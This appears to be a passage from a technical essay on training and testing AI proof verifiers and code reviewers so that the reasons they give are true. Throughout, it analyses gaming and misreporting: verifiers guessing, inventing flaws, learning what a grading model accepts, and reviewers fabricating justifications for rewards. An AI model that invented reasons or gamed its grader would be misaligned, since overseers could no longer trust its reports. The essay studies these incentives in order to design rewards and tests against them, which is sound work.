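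*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the same training can appear to improve or worsen abstention, depending on the wording of the test prompt. It measured abstention with the F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most unanswerable questions and few others. Standard training on maths lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited it to abstain, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining.

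Their own method adds a step before the maths training, in which the model learns to judge which of two pieces of reasoning about the same problem is more trustworthy. Some pairs are deliberately misleading, such as a right answer from a small model beside a wrong one from a larger model. At 14 billion parameters, this step raised the final model's maths score by 2.2 points and its abstention score by 5.6. A larger model labelled the training data by judging each pair eight times, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least five judgments agreed. The trained model may therefore inherit errors that the larger one makes consistently.

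### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards true reasons

None of these rewards depends on whether a stated reason is true. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for its verdicts can score well by guessing or relying on superficial patterns. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues published a way to reward a proof verifier for its reasons as well:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.
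2. They trained a verifier to analyse a proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, or 0 if the report broke the required format.
3. To stop the verifier from inventing flaws, mathematicians graded some of its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the flaws were real and justified the score.
4. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades.
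5. They trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

Because of the multiplication, a right score can't make up for bad reasons. A report with the right score but only invented flaws earned 1 under the old reward and earns 0 under the new one.

The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the grades that rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Having mathematicians grade the same analyses would show how much of the rise this explains.

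In the last two rounds of training, the two models' automatic labels for new proofs entirely replaced human labels, and they agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

Automatic labelling can still penalise a verifier that is right without knowing why. If many runs correctly suspect a flaw but none can name it, the proof is labelled 1, and the verifier learns to approve such proofs. For example, if each run has an independent 5% chance of naming the flaw, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 runs will name it. Discarding unresolved proofs does less harm, but it gives the verifier less practice on unclear cases.

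### Whether the multiplied reward leaves room for doubt

Shao and colleagues don't report how their reward treats a verifier that gives the right score and admits that it can't name a flaw. The published instructions for the meta-verifier suggest an answer, though the trained model may not follow them exactly. For a proof whose true score is 0, a literal reading gives these rewards:

| Verifier's report | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's grade | Total reward |
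|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, a real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, one real flaw and one invented | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, only invented flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0, no flaw named | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 1, no flaw named | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth report gets half marks because its score doesn't match the flaws it lists. An honest rejection that lacks supporting reasons therefore gets some credit, and more than a rejection supported only by invented flaws.

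An unsupported rejection often earns less than an approval. Suppose the proof's true score is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. An unsupported rejection then earns 0.5 × s on average and an approval earns 1 − s, so approval earns more when s is below two thirds. A verifier that is 60% sure of a flaw it can't find would earn an average of 0.30 by rejecting the proof and 0.40 by approving it.

A reviewer can also earn a higher reward by guessing a flaw. If the guess has probability g of being right, rejecting the proof and naming that flaw earns s × g, which is more than the reward for naming nothing when g is above one half. An imperfect meta-verifier makes guessing more attractive. If it gives full marks to 30% of wrong guesses, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns slightly more than an honest admission (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51).

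The meta-verifier barely checks the reasons given for an approval. It is instructed to ignore any praise of the proof, and to accept an analysis that reports no flaws even if the proof has obvious errors. An approval with an invented justification can therefore get as much reward as one based on careful work. An approval that adds "I couldn't follow step 4" might get less, if the meta-verifier treats the remark as a false complaint. This matters less for proofs, which have to show every step clearly to score 1, than for programs, which can be sound even if the reviewer can't trace every branch.

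The same paper does reward a model for admitting errors in its own proof. The model's reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the score for its self-assessment. A model that writes a wrong proof earns 0.24 if it accurately describes the errors and nothing if it calls the proof correct. If it says only that the proof is wrong, without naming an error, it earns 0.12 on the same reading of the instructions.

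### A reward that allows "none found"

One way to leave room for an unsupported verdict is to add a score for reasons instead of multiplying by it. Nobody seems to have tested the following version:

reward = right − (q − right)² + reason score.

The reason score could be 0.3 for a reason that passes a check, 0 for "none found" and −0.6 for a reason that fails. Giving a reason would then raise the expected score only if its chance of passing were above two thirds, by the same arithmetic as Kalai and colleagues' penalties. The reviewer would still have an incentive to state its true confidence, because the stated confidence, q, appears only in the middle term.

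At p = 0.70, the payment reviewer would earn 0.49 on average by approving the change, stating a confidence of 0.70 and writing "none found". But it might do slightly better by claiming that the late-answer routine cancels duplicate charges. If that claim is true exactly when the change is sound, it adds 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.03 on average, so the reward would encourage the reviewer to invent justifications, which it was meant to prevent.

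The check should therefore cover the evidence as well as the claim. The reviewer would have to cite the configuration line that names the routine and the code that cancels the charge, and a made-up citation would almost always fail. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly requires each criticism of an answer to include a witness, which is evidence that lets someone else check the criticism, such as a counterexample or a failing test. *OmniVerifier-M1* has its verifier mark errors in images with boxes, so that a fixed rule can check them instead of a second model that could be fooled.

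Allowing "none found" needn't make the reviewer lazy. If it finds the routine and settles the question, it can give the right verdict with full confidence and earn 1 before any reason score, compared with 0.49 for the hunch. Training could also give a small bonus for correctly naming what is missing. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* accepts a similar complaint, where an answer can't be verified with reasonable effort because critical steps are missing. When developers have removed a file themselves, a program can check whether the reviewer named it.

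The reason score could still distort close decisions. A reviewer that slightly favours approval might reject the change because it can cite a real but trivial fault. The check must therefore also test whether the reason justifies the verdict, as Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier does.

### Testing with the decisive evidence withheld

To test whether a reviewer admits that it has no reason for its verdict, we need cases where we know it can't have one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* created such cases by giving judges only passages written for other claims on similar topics. The same judges also saw each claim with the evidence human annotators had collected, so we can compare the two conditions.

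| Judge | Gave a verdict with the evidence | Share of those verdicts that were right | Gave a verdict without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 of 300 | 75% | 43 of 300 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 of 300 | 81% | 21 of 300 |

The larger model did better in the last column, but it also declined more often when the evidence was there, and it was right on fewer claims overall (156, compared with 186, counting correct answers of "not enough information"). A test needs claims with enough evidence as well as claims without it, because a reviewer that always declined would do perfectly in the last column. These results may not hold for other setups, because the researchers used compressed versions of the models with reasoning switched off.

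The researchers also caution against treating every verdict given without the evidence as an error. A passage written for another claim may still be relevant, and a model may know the answer from memory. In 33 of its 43 cases, the smaller judge gave the same verdict as it had with the evidence. Running the judges with no passages at all would help show how often they answer from memory.

One case shows why the test should score reasons separately. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Models had to quote their evidence, and two copies of the smaller model cited that passage as refuting the claim. A third copy accepted it. The quotation did appear in the material, so a program that checked only for that would have passed it.

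### A test for code reviewers

A tester can rule out memory by writing each case in two versions that differ only in the withheld file. For the payment change, that file is the live configuration, which names a routine that cancels the duplicate charge in one version and a routine that doesn't in the other. Without the file, the reviewer sees the same material in both versions, so it can't use memory or skill to work out which one it has. If half the cases are sound and the tester tells the reviewer this, the correct confidence is 0.5. The reviewer has no basis for any definite claim about what the live routine does.

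These pairs can't show whether a reviewer's hunches are accurate, because they give it nothing to base a hunch on. The test also needs real changes with known outcomes, where the decisive file is missing but indirect clues remain. Those cases show how often the reviewer's unsupported verdicts are right. A third group should contain all the evidence, to catch reviewers that write "none found" too readily.

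The tester should score the verdict, the confidence, the truth of the reasons and the use of "none found" separately. Suppose that three reviewers each judge 100 cases with all the evidence and 100 of the paired cases without the decisive file:

| Result | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, out of 200 | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| Average confidence cost (Brier), file withheld | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
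| Reasons with no basis, file withheld | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| "None found", file withheld | 20 | 95 | 100 |
| "None found", all evidence present | 3 | 5 | 90 |

Accuracy can't distinguish these reviewers. A states a confidence of 0.9 when it should state 0.5, and usually invents a reason. C never invents a reason, but rarely gives one even when the evidence is there. B is the one to use, but its five baseless reasons in 100 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so a payments team might want a larger test before relying on it.

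Where possible, a program should check the reviewer's reasons by running the counterexample or looking up the line the reviewer cites. People should check a sample of the rest, especially if an AI model graded reasons during training, because the reviewer may have learned to give reasons that score well with that model but are wrong.

The tester should run the cases both with and without an instruction that allows "none found", since Li, Zhou and colleagues got opposite results from two prompts. The test should also include kinds of missing evidence that the reviewer did not see in training. A reviewer trained only on missing configuration files might learn to write "none found" whenever a configuration file is absent, but still invent a reason when the missing fact is a library version.
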